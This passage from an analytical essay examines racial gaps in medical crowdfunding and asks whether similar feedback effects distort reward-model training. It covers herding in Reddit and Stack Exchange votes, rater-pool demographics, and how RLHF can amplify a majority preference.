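A better measure of what donors can spare might explain more of the gap. Black and White families differ far more in wealth than in income. In 2016, the median White family had about $171,000 in wealth and the median Black family about $17,600. Middle-class Black families are also more likely to have poor people in their immediate networks, which an average for the organiser's neighbourhood would miss.

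The racial gap is mostly a gap in gift size, and the evidence is mixed on whether money in the network fully explains it. Doerstling's team found that campaigns from richer counties do better mainly because they receive more donations, and less because the donations are larger. If money in the network were the whole explanation, we might expect the racial gap to be mainly in the number of donations too. However, Igra's estimates link income more strongly to gift size, since doubling a city's median income goes with gifts about 25% larger and about 17% more of them. Neither result settles the matter, because counties and cities are crude stand-ins for circles of friends.

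### Do donors discriminate?

Igra found that White, Black, Hispanic and Asian donors all tended to give their largest gifts to White recipients and their smallest to Black ones, which suggests that differences in who donates don't fully explain the gap. He treats this as possible evidence of discrimination, but it could also reflect differences in wealth. A person with little money may still give $10 to a close friend and nothing to an acquaintance, which would lower the average gift in poorer networks. Surnames are also a weak guide to whether a donor is Black, since on average only about a third of the people who share a Black American's surname are Black.

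Donors' responses to photographs may also reveal discrimination. In *The Cost of a Smile*, Yazdani, Chakravarty and Inman analysed more than 4,100 GoFundMe campaigns and found that emotional expressions in photographs were associated with more donations for White recipients but could backfire for Black recipients. They attribute this to a stereotype that Black people are naturally more expressive, which leads donors to read the same expression as a weaker sign of need. This mechanism is specific and plausible, but the expressions were not randomly assigned and may vary with the illness or with who took the picture.

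Zhang's team compared their campaigns with 50,000 others whose pictures showed no person. White fundraisers who showed a face received $4.57 more per gift than these campaigns, while fundraisers from other groups received $3.07 less. Both groups received more gifts than the campaigns without a face. The paper suggests that hiding race could narrow the gap, but people who post a picture of a hospital or a pet may differ in other ways from those who post a portrait. Hiding a face would also have little effect on how friends give, because they already know the recipient.

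The most direct evidence comes from commercial crowdfunding. Zhang's team cites work by Younkin and Kuppuswamy in which potential backers rated identical projects lower in quality when they believed the founder was a Black man. Quality matters differently when people are buying into a product than when they are donating to a medical appeal, so the size of this effect may not carry over to medical crowdfunding.

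Liu's study shows that attitudes can change who donates. After a police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020, Black Lives Matter protests spread across the country. Before the killing, active campaigns for Black and non-Black recipients each received just under four donations a day. Over the following months, donations to Black recipients rose by roughly 8 to 11% relative to donations to non-Black recipients. More than 85% of the extra donations came from donors whom the researchers estimated to be non-Black. The increase was smaller in counties where earlier surveys and tests had found more prejudice against Black people.

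However, the average gift did not change. Greater sympathy brought in more donors but didn't close the gap in gift size, which is easier to explain if that gap depends largely on what donors can afford. The gap could also reflect a bias that the protests didn't change. Some discrimination seems likely given this evidence, but we can't tell from these studies how much of the gap it causes.

### Does the site favour some campaigns?

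GoFundMe could widen the gap by showing some campaigns to more people. *Health inequities in medical crowdfunding* concludes that algorithms and design features reinforce existing advantages. If campaigns for Black recipients raise less at first, they would get less exposure in search results that favour popular campaigns.

There is slight evidence that compounding widens the gap. Black recipients made up 5.3% of the American campaigns that Saleh's team found on the Discover page, compared with 8% in Kenworthy's random sample and 10% in Liu's much larger one. But the three teams worked in different years and identified race in different ways. Even if the difference is real, the Discover page may list campaigns that have already raised a lot, without making them raise more.

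GoFundMe doesn't disclose how it ranks campaigns, and researchers can't see how many people view each page. None of these studies changed a campaign's position and measured the result. The argument against the site's design therefore relies on a plausible mechanism, with little direct evidence.

### Does compounding widen the gap?

None of these studies isolates compounding as a cause of the racial gap. The crowdfunding evidence therefore doesn't establish that feedback will turn a small group disadvantage into a large one in reward models.

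A gap that grows during a campaign isn't enough to establish compounding. Suppose one campaign receives $100 a day and another $80, with no donor influencing any other. They are $200 apart after ten days and $400 apart after twenty, yet the second has always raised 80% as much as the first.

Compounding can also leave the percentage gap unchanged, as proportional feedback did on average in the urn. Suppose an organiser's friends make n donations, and each donation leads on average to k further donations, with k below 1. Those donations lead to others in turn, and the total is

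n + nk + nk² + … = n / (1 − k).

With k = 0.2, a campaign that starts with 50 donations from friends ends with 62.5, and one that starts with 40 ends with 50. The gap grows from 10 donations to 12.5, but the second campaign still gets 80% as many as the first.

For the percentage gap to widen, k must be larger for the campaign that is ahead. If k is 0.2 for the first campaign and 0.1 for the second, the totals are 62.5 and 44.4, so the second campaign gets 71% as many donations as the first. A site that promotes popular campaigns could cause such a difference. The donors' networks could also cause it, since a donor who passes the link on to richer friends will probably bring in more donations.

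The first donation might also be a threshold, as the Kickstarter experiments suggested. A group whose campaigns often fail to get one would then fall much further behind. But only 2.3% of the campaigns in Kenworthy's sample received nothing, so such a threshold can't explain much of the gap among medical campaigns.

Compounding could work through gift size instead. If the first gifts to Black recipients are smaller, later donors might feel comfortable giving little too, as some participants did in the experiments with mock campaigns. Overall, later gifts in Igra's data are only slightly smaller than early ones. If the first gift is $100, his model predicts around $90 for the hundredth. The model doesn't test whether the gap between Black and White recipients grows from one gift to the next, although his ordered record of 412,837 donations would allow that test.

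Liu's team comes closest to following the groups over time. Two weeks after launch, campaigns for Black recipients had raised an average of 8% of their goal, and campaigns for other recipients had raised 10%. The final averages were 37% and 43%. Black recipients therefore went from 80% of the others' progress to 86%, which gives no sign that the relative gap widened. This is only a hint, because rounding could account for the change, and the same table lists an overall two-week average of 2%, which can't be right if the groups averaged 8% and 10%. Compounding could also have had most of its effect in the first two weeks.

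The protests of 2020 provide a different test because they brought new donors to campaigns already running. For about five weeks, Black recipients received roughly one extra donation a day. Within twelve weeks, the increase had almost disappeared. If extra donors reliably attracted enough others to replace themselves, the increase should have outlasted the public attention that started it.

Weaker compounding could still have occurred. If each new donor brought in fewer than one more on average while interest in the protests declined, the daily totals would look much the same. Campaigns also last only about three months on average, so by August many of those that had received the extra donations were over, and newer ones had replaced them. The data include only the latest 100 donations to each campaign, so the dates of earlier ones are estimates. This affects about one campaign in nine, including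 the most popular ones, where runaway growth would be easiest to find.

Researchers could test whether compounding widens the gap by giving a first donation to randomly chosen campaigns for Black and White recipients, then comparing how many further donations it brought in for each group. If it helped White recipients proportionally more, compounding would be widening the percentage gap. If it helped both groups in the same proportion, the gap would have to come from the size and wealth of recipients' networks, from discrimination, or from how the site displays their campaigns.

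## How much herding is there in public votes used to train reward models?

Public votes are the feedback closest to crowdfunding. Randomly giving votes is much cheaper than randomly giving donations, and researchers have done it with tens of thousands of posts and comments. In these experiments, an extra upvote raised the average final score by at most a quarter. A reward model usually learns only which of two comments scored higher, and a boost of that size changes this only when the scores would otherwise have been close.

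### How Stanford turns Reddit scores into preferences

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities, such as askculinary and legaladvice. Both comments in a pair reply to the same question, and the label records which one had the higher score. A comment's score starts at 1, rises by one with each upvote and falls by one with each downvote.

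To select the pairs, Stanford started from the top 1,000 posts in each community, because Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more, and searched for the 25 posts most similar to each one. This gave up to 7,500 posts per community. The team dropped posts that scored below 10, comments that scored below 2, and comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who had asked the question. It took at most 50 comments from any post so that a few very large threads wouldn't dominate the data, since even 50 comments can form 1,225 pairs.

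Because of the score threshold, a comment buried by an early downvote usually isn't in the data, even as the lower-scored comment in a pair. A reward model trained on SHP therefore can't learn whether such a comment was better or worse than the comments it competed with.

Stanford then used a timing rule to deal with the exposure bias that favours early comments, but its documentation gives two conflicting versions of the rule. In the introduction, comment A counts as preferred to comment B if A came later and still scored higher. In the list of selection criteria, A must have been written "no later than B", which would keep exactly the pairs in which early exposure could explain the win. The version in the list must be a mistake, because the seconds_difference field, which gives the number of seconds by which the winning comment followed the losing one, is never negative. The winner therefore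 always came later or in the same second.

### What the timing rule removes

Suppose that 300 people see the early comment and 200 see the later one. If 10% of viewers upvote each comment, the early one gets 30 upvotes and the later one gets 20, so Stanford discards the pair. If 20% upvote the later comment instead, it gets 40 upvotes to the early comment's 30, and Stanford keeps the pair. A comment's upvotes are about equal to its number of viewers times the share who upvote it, so a comment that had fewer viewers but got more upvotes must have been upvoted by a larger share of them.

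This reasoning holds only if the later comment had fewer viewers and s did not depend on the score that viewers saw. Reddit can break both conditions, because it displays scores and by default moves well-rated comments up the thread. If the later of two equally good comments happens to get a run of quick upvotes, it may climb above the other, which brings it more viewers and perhaps more upvotes per viewer. If it finishes on 60 and the earlier one on 40, the pair enters the data with the later comment labelled as better. If the earlier comment had been the lucky one, Stanford would have discarded the pair.

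The rule therefore removes the advantage of posting first, but not any advantage a comment gains from already being ahead. Stanford acknowledges this herding and warns that its labels may differ from those of people who voted independently, because scores are public and a high score attracts more upvotes.

The rule may also bias a reward model towards traits of late comments, because the winner in each pair is always the later comment. If late commenters tend to write longer answers or refer back to what others have written, the model could learn to favour those habits merely because of how Stanford chose the pairs.

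### Do developers still use this kind of data?

Public votes became training data for preference models early on. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from the AI company Anthropic, describes 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, the family of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. It also used data from Reddit and Wikipedia's edit history. The model was trained on all this data first, then on a smaller set of purpose-made comparisons. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, the successor to SHP, adds Stack Exchange data and has between one and ten million rows.

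The practice continued on a larger scale in 2025. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked on Alibaba's Qwen language models, trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They first compared three sources by training models on 800,000 pairs from each. The model trained on Reddit votes agreed with 55.1% of human choices from Arena, only slightly better than chance, while the Stack Exchange model agreed with 62.8%.

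They then used the Stack Exchange model as the starting point for a reward model in Qwen's internal training. The chatbot trained with this reward model scored 64.5 on an in-house coding test and 78.1 on creative writing, compared with 56.6 and 73.5 when the reward model didn't start from the Stack Exchange model. Public votes have therefore influenced training at a major AI developer, though only as a first stage, before the reward model was trained on the developer's own preference data.

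Wang and colleagues formed each pair by randomly sampling two answers to the same question and preferring the one with more net votes, counting the asker's acceptance as an extra vote. They did not require the preferred answer to have been posted later, so this much larger dataset lacks the protection against early exposure that Stanford built into SHP. Stack Exchange ranks answers by votes by default, so an early answer can benefit both from being first and from staying near the top.

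Researchers also still use votes to study preferences. *PrefPalette* (2025) takes 10,000 pairs of comments from each of 680 Reddit communities, about 6.8 million pairs in all, and treats the comment with more upvotes as the preferred one. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses upvotes on jokes and stories, among other signals. It also notes that popular jokes get copied around the web, so they may appear many times in a language model's pretraining data. The model might therefore base its prediction of a joke's popularity on that repetition rather than on the writing.

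### What one extra vote does

Muchnik and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly assigned 101,281 comments on a social news website to receive an upvote, a downvote, or no added vote. The upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users corrected the added downvotes, so those had no lasting effect.

That site listed comments by recency, so an extra upvote couldn't move a comment up the page. The 25% gap is therefore close to a pure measure of herding. Part of it came from people changing their opinion and part from higher turnout, which raised scores because most votes on the site were upvotes. The effect varied by topic and by whether the people involved were friends or enemies. We can't tell from the final gap whether the lead was still growing or already shrinking as the crowd corrected itself.

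For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran similar experiments on Reddit itself between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post or comment and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote.

| Experiment | After an extra upvote | After an extra downvote |
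|---|---|---|
| Muchnik, comments | 25% higher | corrected by users |
| Reddit, posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Reddit, comments | no reliable change in the average | 37% lower |

An extra upvote also made a Reddit post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain mostly to visibility, because an upvote moves a post up the rankings and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. If so, their result for posts is mainly evidence of exposure bias.

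The comments matter more for reward models, because SHP consists of comments. For pairwise labels, we want to know how often a boosted comment outscores another, and the average is a poor guide to that because a few comments get enormous scores. A rank-based test found that upvoted comments had a small advantage. At every delay, the shares of boosted and untouched comments above any given score differed by at most about 6 percentage points, so a boosted comment had at most about a 56% chance of beating a randomly chosen untouched one, counting ties as half a win. The advantage almost disappeared when the vote came an hour late.

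I would not lean hard on the comment results, though.

The program was equally likely to choose each treatment, but the data contain 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted ones and 28,952 untouched ones. Chance would almost never produce groups this uneven. The paper's introduction also mentions 128,316 comments, while its results cover 96,486. If comments dropped out for reasons connected with their votes, the groups are no longer comparable. The three groups of posts are nearly equal in size, so the part of the study on posts looks sound.

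The two teams disagree about downvotes, and the layout of the sites may explain why. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long thread a single downvote can hide a new comment before anyone can offset the vote. On the site that Muchnik's team used, a downvoted comment kept its place, and other users could still upvote it.

### Order and amount

If herding raises a campaign's donations by 25%, the recipient gets 25% more money, but the same boost to a comment may not change the preference data. Suppose that without herding, comment A would have scored 20 and comment B 30. A 25% boost raises A's score to 25, which is still lower than B's, so the reward model receives the same label as before. If B would have scored 24, the boost flips the label. In general, a 25% boost to one comment can flip the label only if the other comment's score is less than 25% higher.

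This makes pairwise labels less sensitive to herding than donation totals are, but herding can still change them. Most answers on Stack Exchange get fewer than ten upvotes, according to Wang and colleagues, so one or two votes decide many pairs. A comment that overtakes several others in score also reverses several labels at once.

Herding can flip labels either at random or in a way that is related to the text, and the damage depends on which it does. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes random label errors, which neural networks often tolerate well, from errors that consistently push in one direction, which a reward model is likely to learn.

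Suppose people voting independently would prefer answers with a worked example in 80% of pairs, and accidental early votes reverse the result in 10% of pairs, regardless of what the answers contain. Worked examples then win 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model still scores answers with worked examples higher, but the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05.

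Suppose the first people to arrive in a thread like quick jokes and others follow them, so that herding consistently favours jokes. If this raises the jokes' share of wins from 50% to 53%, the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.12 where there should be none. With the weak penalty from the earlier example (β = 0.1), the fully optimised chatbot would then write the joking answer 3.3 times as often as an alternative that was equally likely at the start. A small, consistent bias can therefore do more harm than a large amount of random error. None of the voting experiments measured which kinds of writing benefit most from herding, and this is probably the most important gap in the evidence.

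Developers can also reintroduce the size of the scores by filtering the pairs. Stanford suggests training only on pairs in which the winner scored, for example, at least twice as much as the loser. This protects the order against modest herding, because a comment that reached double its rival's score with a 25% boost would still have scored 1.6 times as much without it. However, the boost now affects which pairs qualify, and 25% is only an average. If herding occasionally multiplies a comment's score several times, a filter that keeps the widest gaps will disproportionately select those pairs.

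It isn't clear that filtering helps in practice. For cooking questions, Stanford found that training on pairs whose scores differed by at least a factor of two, with no more than five pairs per post, improved predictions for test pairs whose scores differed by less than a factor of 3.5. But the test labels also came from Reddit votes, so a model that had learned the effects of herding would score better by reproducing them.

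Wang and colleagues sorted Stack Exchange pairs into four bands by the difference in votes, trained a model on each band, and tested the models on data from outside the forum. The model trained on gaps of one or two votes agreed with human choices from Arena 63.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the model trained on gaps of eleven or more. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, the narrowest band scored lowest, at 79.9% against 84 to 86% for the others, but it scored highest on a similar test called RM-Bench. If accidental flips had ruined the close pairs, we would expect the narrowest band to do badly on all three tests. Accidental flips could still be fairly common, since a model can learn the right order from noisy labels, and a consistent bias could affect all four bands alike.

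The same team tried to clean the data with an existing reward model, removing pairs in which it disagreed with the voters. Models trained only on the removed pairs agreed with about 38% of Arena choices, far below chance. Wang and colleagues argue that such contradictions are genuine human preferences and that developers shouldn't assume they are noise. The result doesn't support either interpretation, because pairs selected for contradicting a reward model teach the opposite of that model whether the votes were sincere, copied or accidental.

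### Estimating how people would have voted

With a full record of who voted in what order, one can try to subtract the effects of herding and position. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, do this for Stack Exchange. They model the chance that the next vote on an answer is positive as

σ(q + λR + νL + c/(1 + D)).

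Here q is the answer's quality, R summarises how positive the earlier votes were, L is the answer's length relative to the others, and D is its position on the page, with 1 at the top. The weights λ, ν and c measure how much voters respond to earlier votes, length and position. The method estimates these weights, and q for each answer, from the voting records.

Under the formula, herding and position alone can give two answers different chances of another upvote. Suppose q and L are zero for both answers, and λ and c are both 1. The first answer is at the top and 90% of its votes so far are positive, so its chance of another upvote is σ(0.9 + 0.5), or 80%. The second is in fourth place with evenly split votes, so its chance is σ(0.5 + 0.2), or 67%.

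Once it has the weights, the method predicts how people would have voted if every answer had been shown with the same mix of positions and earlier votes. An upvote earned far down the page then counts for more, as does a vote against the prevailing opinion. In one toy example, two answers each receive three upvotes in a row, one always in first place and the other always in second. The estimated quality is 0.486 for the second-place answer and 0.466 for the first-place answer.

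On artificial votes that the team generated from the same model, the method recovered the true order better than the raw totals did, which mainly confirms that the fitting works. The true quality of real answers is unknown, so the team compared its ranking with the tone of users' comments and with helpfulness ratings by the language model GPT-4o. On the politics site, raw votes put roughly 54% of pairs in the same order as GPT-4o, while the adjusted scores did so for 63%. The adjusted ranking beat both the raw votes and an older correction method in about three-quarters of the 120 communities.

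A move from 54% to 63% would change many pairwise labels, but these checks are weak. GPT-4o saw the users' comments when it rated the answers, so the two measures aren't independent. We also can't attribute the whole gain to removing herding. A raw total grows with the number of voters, whereas the model uses whether each vote is positive or negative. Ignoring the number of votes may by itself bring the ranking closer to GPT-4o's.

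The method also makes the strong assumption that relative length is the only feature visible before reading that could affect both an answer's standing on the page and the next vote. An author's reputation could also affect both, but the model leaves it out. The data don't record people who read an answer without voting, so the method can't distinguish an answer that few people saw from one that many people saw but didn't vote on.

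The adjustment isn't possible for SHP because the dataset contains final scores and posting times but not the sequence of votes. Stack Exchange data include the sequence, so a developer could in principle adjust the votes before forming pairs. Liu, Wang and Lee used their estimates to re-rank answers and did not train a reward model on them.

Their estimates also suggest that herding varies by community, with high conformity on mathematical sites and very little on sites where users discuss how a community should run. Yet Wang and colleagues found that a model trained only on votes from the mathematics site did about as well on general tests as one trained on all of Stack Exchange. The comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that a more conformist community produces much worse training data.

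### Do votes depend on the writer's gender?

The average answer score on Stack Overflow was 2.04 for men and 1.69 for women in a study of about 418,000 people who had answered questions since 2017. The study, *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (Amendola, Rulli and colleagues, 2026), inferred their gender from their names and countries.

To check whether quality explained the difference, they took questions that both a man and a woman had answered and had several language models pick the best answer without seeing names. They found no difference in quality between the men's and women's answers. They also compared the models' picks with the answers askers had accepted. Askers passed over a woman's answer for a man's about as often as the reverse, and the rates differed by less than two percentage points.

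This is more reassuring about askers than about voters, because a single person decides which answer to accept, while the score comes from a crowd that can see earlier votes. It's also hard to say which programming answer is best. The study's human raters agreed only weakly when choosing between pairs of answers, so the study could have missed small differences in quality.

The gap in scores between men and women wouldn't necessarily carry over to a reward model. Preference pairs compare answers to the same question, and men and women may answer different questions. If men more often answer popular questions, their average score rises even if their answers do no better than women's in direct comparisons. The gap would carry over if women's answers lost to equally good answers by men in the same thread and the two groups also wrote differently. The second condition is needed because the reward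 model's input includes the text of an answer but not its author's name.

Stack Overflow has one mechanism that closely resembles cumulative advantage in crowdfunding. Upvotes and accepted answers add to a user's public reputation score, and earlier research that Amendola and colleagues cite found that users are more likely to upvote people with a high reputation, regardless of quality. Past success would then bring further success across all of a person's answers. Men start with an advantage because their average reputation was 1,529, compared with 973 for women.

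Most of the reputation gap between men and women seems to come from differences in activity. In *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (2018), women had 55% of men's average reputation but wrote only 49% as many answers. If voters were heavily penalising women, we would expect the reputation gap to be wider than the answer gap. The comparison is rough, because people also earn reputation by asking questions, which women did more often.

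The larger imbalance is in who takes part. Women made up 11% of the people who answered, and on average they wrote fewer answers and cast fewer upvotes than men, which works out to about 8% of the group's answers and 9% of its upvotes. Name-based bias is probably weaker on Reddit, because most users are anonymous, but Stanford warns that Reddit users are also disproportionately male and from rich, Western, English-speaking countries.

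### Scores as a guide to what AI systems quote

AI systems can pass on the effects of early votes even without a reward model. Reddit Answers is a search tool that finds relevant threads and writes a summary with quotations from users. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, sent the tool each of 10,000 questions three times and compared the comments it used with unused comments from the same threads.

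The comments the tool selected had typically outscored 91% of their thread, while the typical unselected comment had outscored 45%. A one-standard-deviation rise in this percentile multiplied the odds of selection by 2.88, a larger effect than that of any other feature the team measured. The tool also favoured early comments. The median selected comment appeared 1.2 hours after the post, and the median unselected one after 5.9 hours. SHP keeps only pairs in which the later comment scored higher, so it would have discarded many of the pairs in which a selected comment outscored another.

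The audit didn't assign votes at random, so comments may have been both upvoted and selected because they were good. Another of its results avoids part of this problem. Goyal and colleagues wrote each question from a real Reddit post, so they knew at least one directly relevant post. In large communities, the odds that the tool found this post were 24% higher for each 2.7-fold increase in its score. Relevance can't easily explain that, although popular posts may be better written or may have attracted better replies.

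The audit didn't measure whether people upvote the comments that Reddit Answers quotes. If they do, the new exposure would extend a comment's early lead, and a dataset collected later from the same threads would contain scores that an AI system had helped to raise.

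## What skew remains when raters judge separately and see no votes?

Most preference data comes from blind comparisons, which rule out herding, and the analogy with crowdfunding depends most on herding. But some groups still supply more of the judgements than others, and training can turn a modest majority into near unanimity.

### How blind is a blind comparison?

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that Arena picks which two models answer a visitor's question and reveals their names only after the vote. Visitors who recognise a model's style might still favour it for its reputation.

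Earlier votes also affect which models later visitors see. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's own account of its methods, the site pairs closely matched models more often because their order is the hardest to settle. It scores models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results of the pairings, so those that appear more often don't gain the advantage they would have if it ranked by total wins. A model that beats an opponent in 60 of 100 meetings gets the same score as one that beats it in 600 of 1,000, and the extra votes only make the score more precise.

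Publicity could also change who votes, since the number of votes jumps when Arena adds new models or updates its leaderboard. We can't tell from vote counts alone whether the new voters have different tastes.

### Who are the raters?

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that paid annotators do much of this work, usually through managed contractors. Little data about them is public. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) lists missing information about raters among the main gaps in existing data. One exception is *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which reports that the raters for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, all lived in the UK and spoke English as their first language. 54% were women and 81% were White, but only 3% were 65 or older. A pool can thus resemble one country's population in gender and ethnicity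 but include few of its older people and nobody living elsewhere.

Volunteers can be far less balanced. More than 13,500 people wrote and rated messages for OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that respondents to a survey of these volunteers were 89.1% male, with a median age of 26. Only 270 people answered, about 2% of the volunteers, and the team advertised the survey on the project's Discord server, where the most active members were most likely to see it. The share of men among all volunteers could be quite different. But a small number of active members contributed a large part of the data, so their demographics matter more.

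The project also shows that recruitment can spread through networks, as it does in crowdfunding. Spanish was one of the two dominant languages, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute this to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. Those figures' followers joined because of someone they knew of, but this doesn't mean they copied one another's ratings.

Arena's voters are self-selected. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total at more than three million votes. The voters are anonymous, so the votes don't show how many are women or over 55. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that people choose both whether to visit and whether to vote, so even a balanced group of visitors could produce unbalanced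 votes.

The company behind the site, then called LMArena, argues that anonymous contests and a changing set of users reduce bias. Anonymity limits the effect of reputation, and high turnover keeps a few enthusiasts from dominating, but neither brings in people who never visit the site. The company also states that votes have already changed how models are trained, which fits with the reward models that Driss's team trained on Arena choices.

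Checks on individual votes don't solve this problem either. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a similar site that ran for four days, online and at a conference on language models in San Francisco. The organisers discarded votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers, which left 1,291 of 1,685. Voters also passed 100 of 102 attention checks, but people at a conference on language models may want different things from a chatbot than most users do.

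Researchers can recruit raters by quota instead. PRISM paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to language models and rate the answers. Kirk's team recruited at least 300 people in each of the UK and the US to match the national census by age, ethnicity and gender, and set quotas for 33 other national samples. The full sample still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. Of the 530 participants who returned for *PRISM-X* (2026), 47% lived in the UK or the US.

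Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited far more people (23,404), but only from those two countries. They set quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity, politics and country. In the part of this data that *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses, Democrats cast 3,740 votes and Republicans 2,998. Petrova's team criticises Arena for relying on self-selected raters. The criticism is sound, though all three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to recruited participants.

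The people who use chatbots have changed. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 44% of American men and 44% of American women reported using ChatGPT. Two years earlier, men had been 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots. OpenAI's *2026q1 update* (2026) reports that more than half of the ChatGPT users whose gender it could infer had typically feminine names. A mostly male pool from 2023 therefore represents users less well now than it did then. The pool's age mix is closer to that of current users, because people under 35 still send the largest share of messages.

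### Do different raters choose differently?

An unbalanced pool distorts a preference only if the groups disagree. Suppose one group makes up a share w of the raters, but w* of the people the model will serve. If its members prefer an answer with probability p₁ and everyone else does with probability p₂, the pool misstates support for the answer by

(w − w*) × (p₁ − p₂).

Suppose 89% of raters are men when half should be, and men prefer a given answer 55% of the time and women 50%. The measured preference rate is then too high by (0.89 − 0.50) × (0.55 − 0.50), or about 2 percentage points.

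Petrova and colleagues found that age divided raters the most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28. The figure was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth.

These ranks probably overstate the disagreement. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small difference in taste could move one several places. To predict the effect on a reward model, we would need to know how often each group preferred each answer.

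Age also affects how often raters declare a tie. Those aged 55 or over did so in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for those under 35. If a developer discards ties, older raters lose about 3% of their influence relative to younger ones, which is small compared with the imbalance in most rater pools.

PRISM tests more directly who loses. It let samples of raters pick their favourite among 21 models, then measured how much other people liked the choice. The population as a whole tended to be less satisfied with the model when 100 American men picked it than when a representative 100 did. A sample of 100 White Americans seemed to pick better than a representative sample for the population on average, but worse for people who weren't White.

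No model could have pleased everyone. Even the best American choice beat three randomly selected rivals only 45% of the time. The experiment also tested a choice between finished models, so it shows that the make-up of a pool can matter, but not how much of the effect would pass through a reward model.

Raters differ in what they ask as well as in what they like. OpenAI's GPT models did worse in PRISM than in Arena data, perhaps because PRISM steered people towards values and controversies, while Arena attracts more coding and practical tasks. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that Arena voters who asked maths and coding questions favoured models with high coding scores, while those who wanted writing or casual conversation tended to disfavour them.

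This difference in topics is less of a problem for a reward model than a difference between raters. The model's input includes the prompt, so it can learn different preferences for code and for letters. But the input usually doesn't identify the rater, so when two groups disagree about the same answers to the same prompt, the model has to give each answer one score for both groups.

### How a 62% majority becomes 99%

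In the earlier pool, 70% of raters prefer answer X to answer Y with probability 0.8, and the other 30% prefer X with probability 0.2. X therefore wins 62% of comparisons, which gives a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.49.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove what happens when training reaches its optimum. If a share p of raters prefer X, then

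new(X) / new(Y) = ref(X) / ref(Y) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

The trained model's odds equal its starting odds times the raters' odds when β = 1, and its starting odds times the tenth power of the raters' odds when β = 0.1. The table shows the result when the reference model writes X and Y equally often and the raters split into the same two groups in different proportions.

| Share of raters in the group that favours X | Pooled preference for X | How often the model writes X, β = 1 | How often the model writes X, β = 0.1 |
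|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 53% | 53% | 77% |
| 60% | 56% | 56% | 92% |
| 70% | 62% | 62% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 74% | 74% | 99.997% |

The first small imbalance has the largest effect. At β = 0.1, moving from an even pool to 55–45 raises X's share of the output by 27 percentage points, although the pooled preference moves by only three.

These settings are realistic, since Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, a 51% majority would give X 98% of the output. But β means little without the scale of the rewards, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

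Whether near unanimity is bad depends on whom the model serves. Suppose its users resemble the 70–30 pool. If it writes X 62% of the time, matching the raters' proportions, users get the answer they prefer 53% of the time on average. If it writes X 99.3% of the time, that average rises to 62%. But only the larger group benefits, going from 57% to 80%, while the smaller group falls from 43% to 20%.

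Suppose the users are evenly split and only the raters are 70–30. Average satisfaction is then 50% with or without amplification, which only shifts satisfaction from one group to the other.

### What the reference model contributes

The trained model can also favor the response that fewer raters prefer. If 62% of raters prefer X but the reference model writes it only 10% of the time, the trained model writes X about 15% of the time with β = 1. With β = 0.1, the raters' preference outweighs the low starting odds, and X reaches about 94%.

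Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the trained model's output matches the raters' proportions when β = 1 and the reference model gives the answers equal probability. They call it "preference collapse" when the trained model virtually ignores a minority preference, and trace it to a reference model that already strongly favours one answer. A very low β can produce the same outcome when the reference model favours neither answer, so a developer who sees collapse can't assume that the raters caused it.

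To see how uneven reference models are, Xiao's team had Llama-2-7B generate two random responses to each of many prompts. The model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. Length is probably one reason, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so it shrinks rapidly as the response gets longer.

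This measurement may exaggerate the problem. There are far more possible long answers than short ones, so a low probability for one long answer doesn't mean that the model rarely writes long answers. Comparing two individual texts also doesn't measure the total probability of all the answers a group of users would like, which is what matters for that group.

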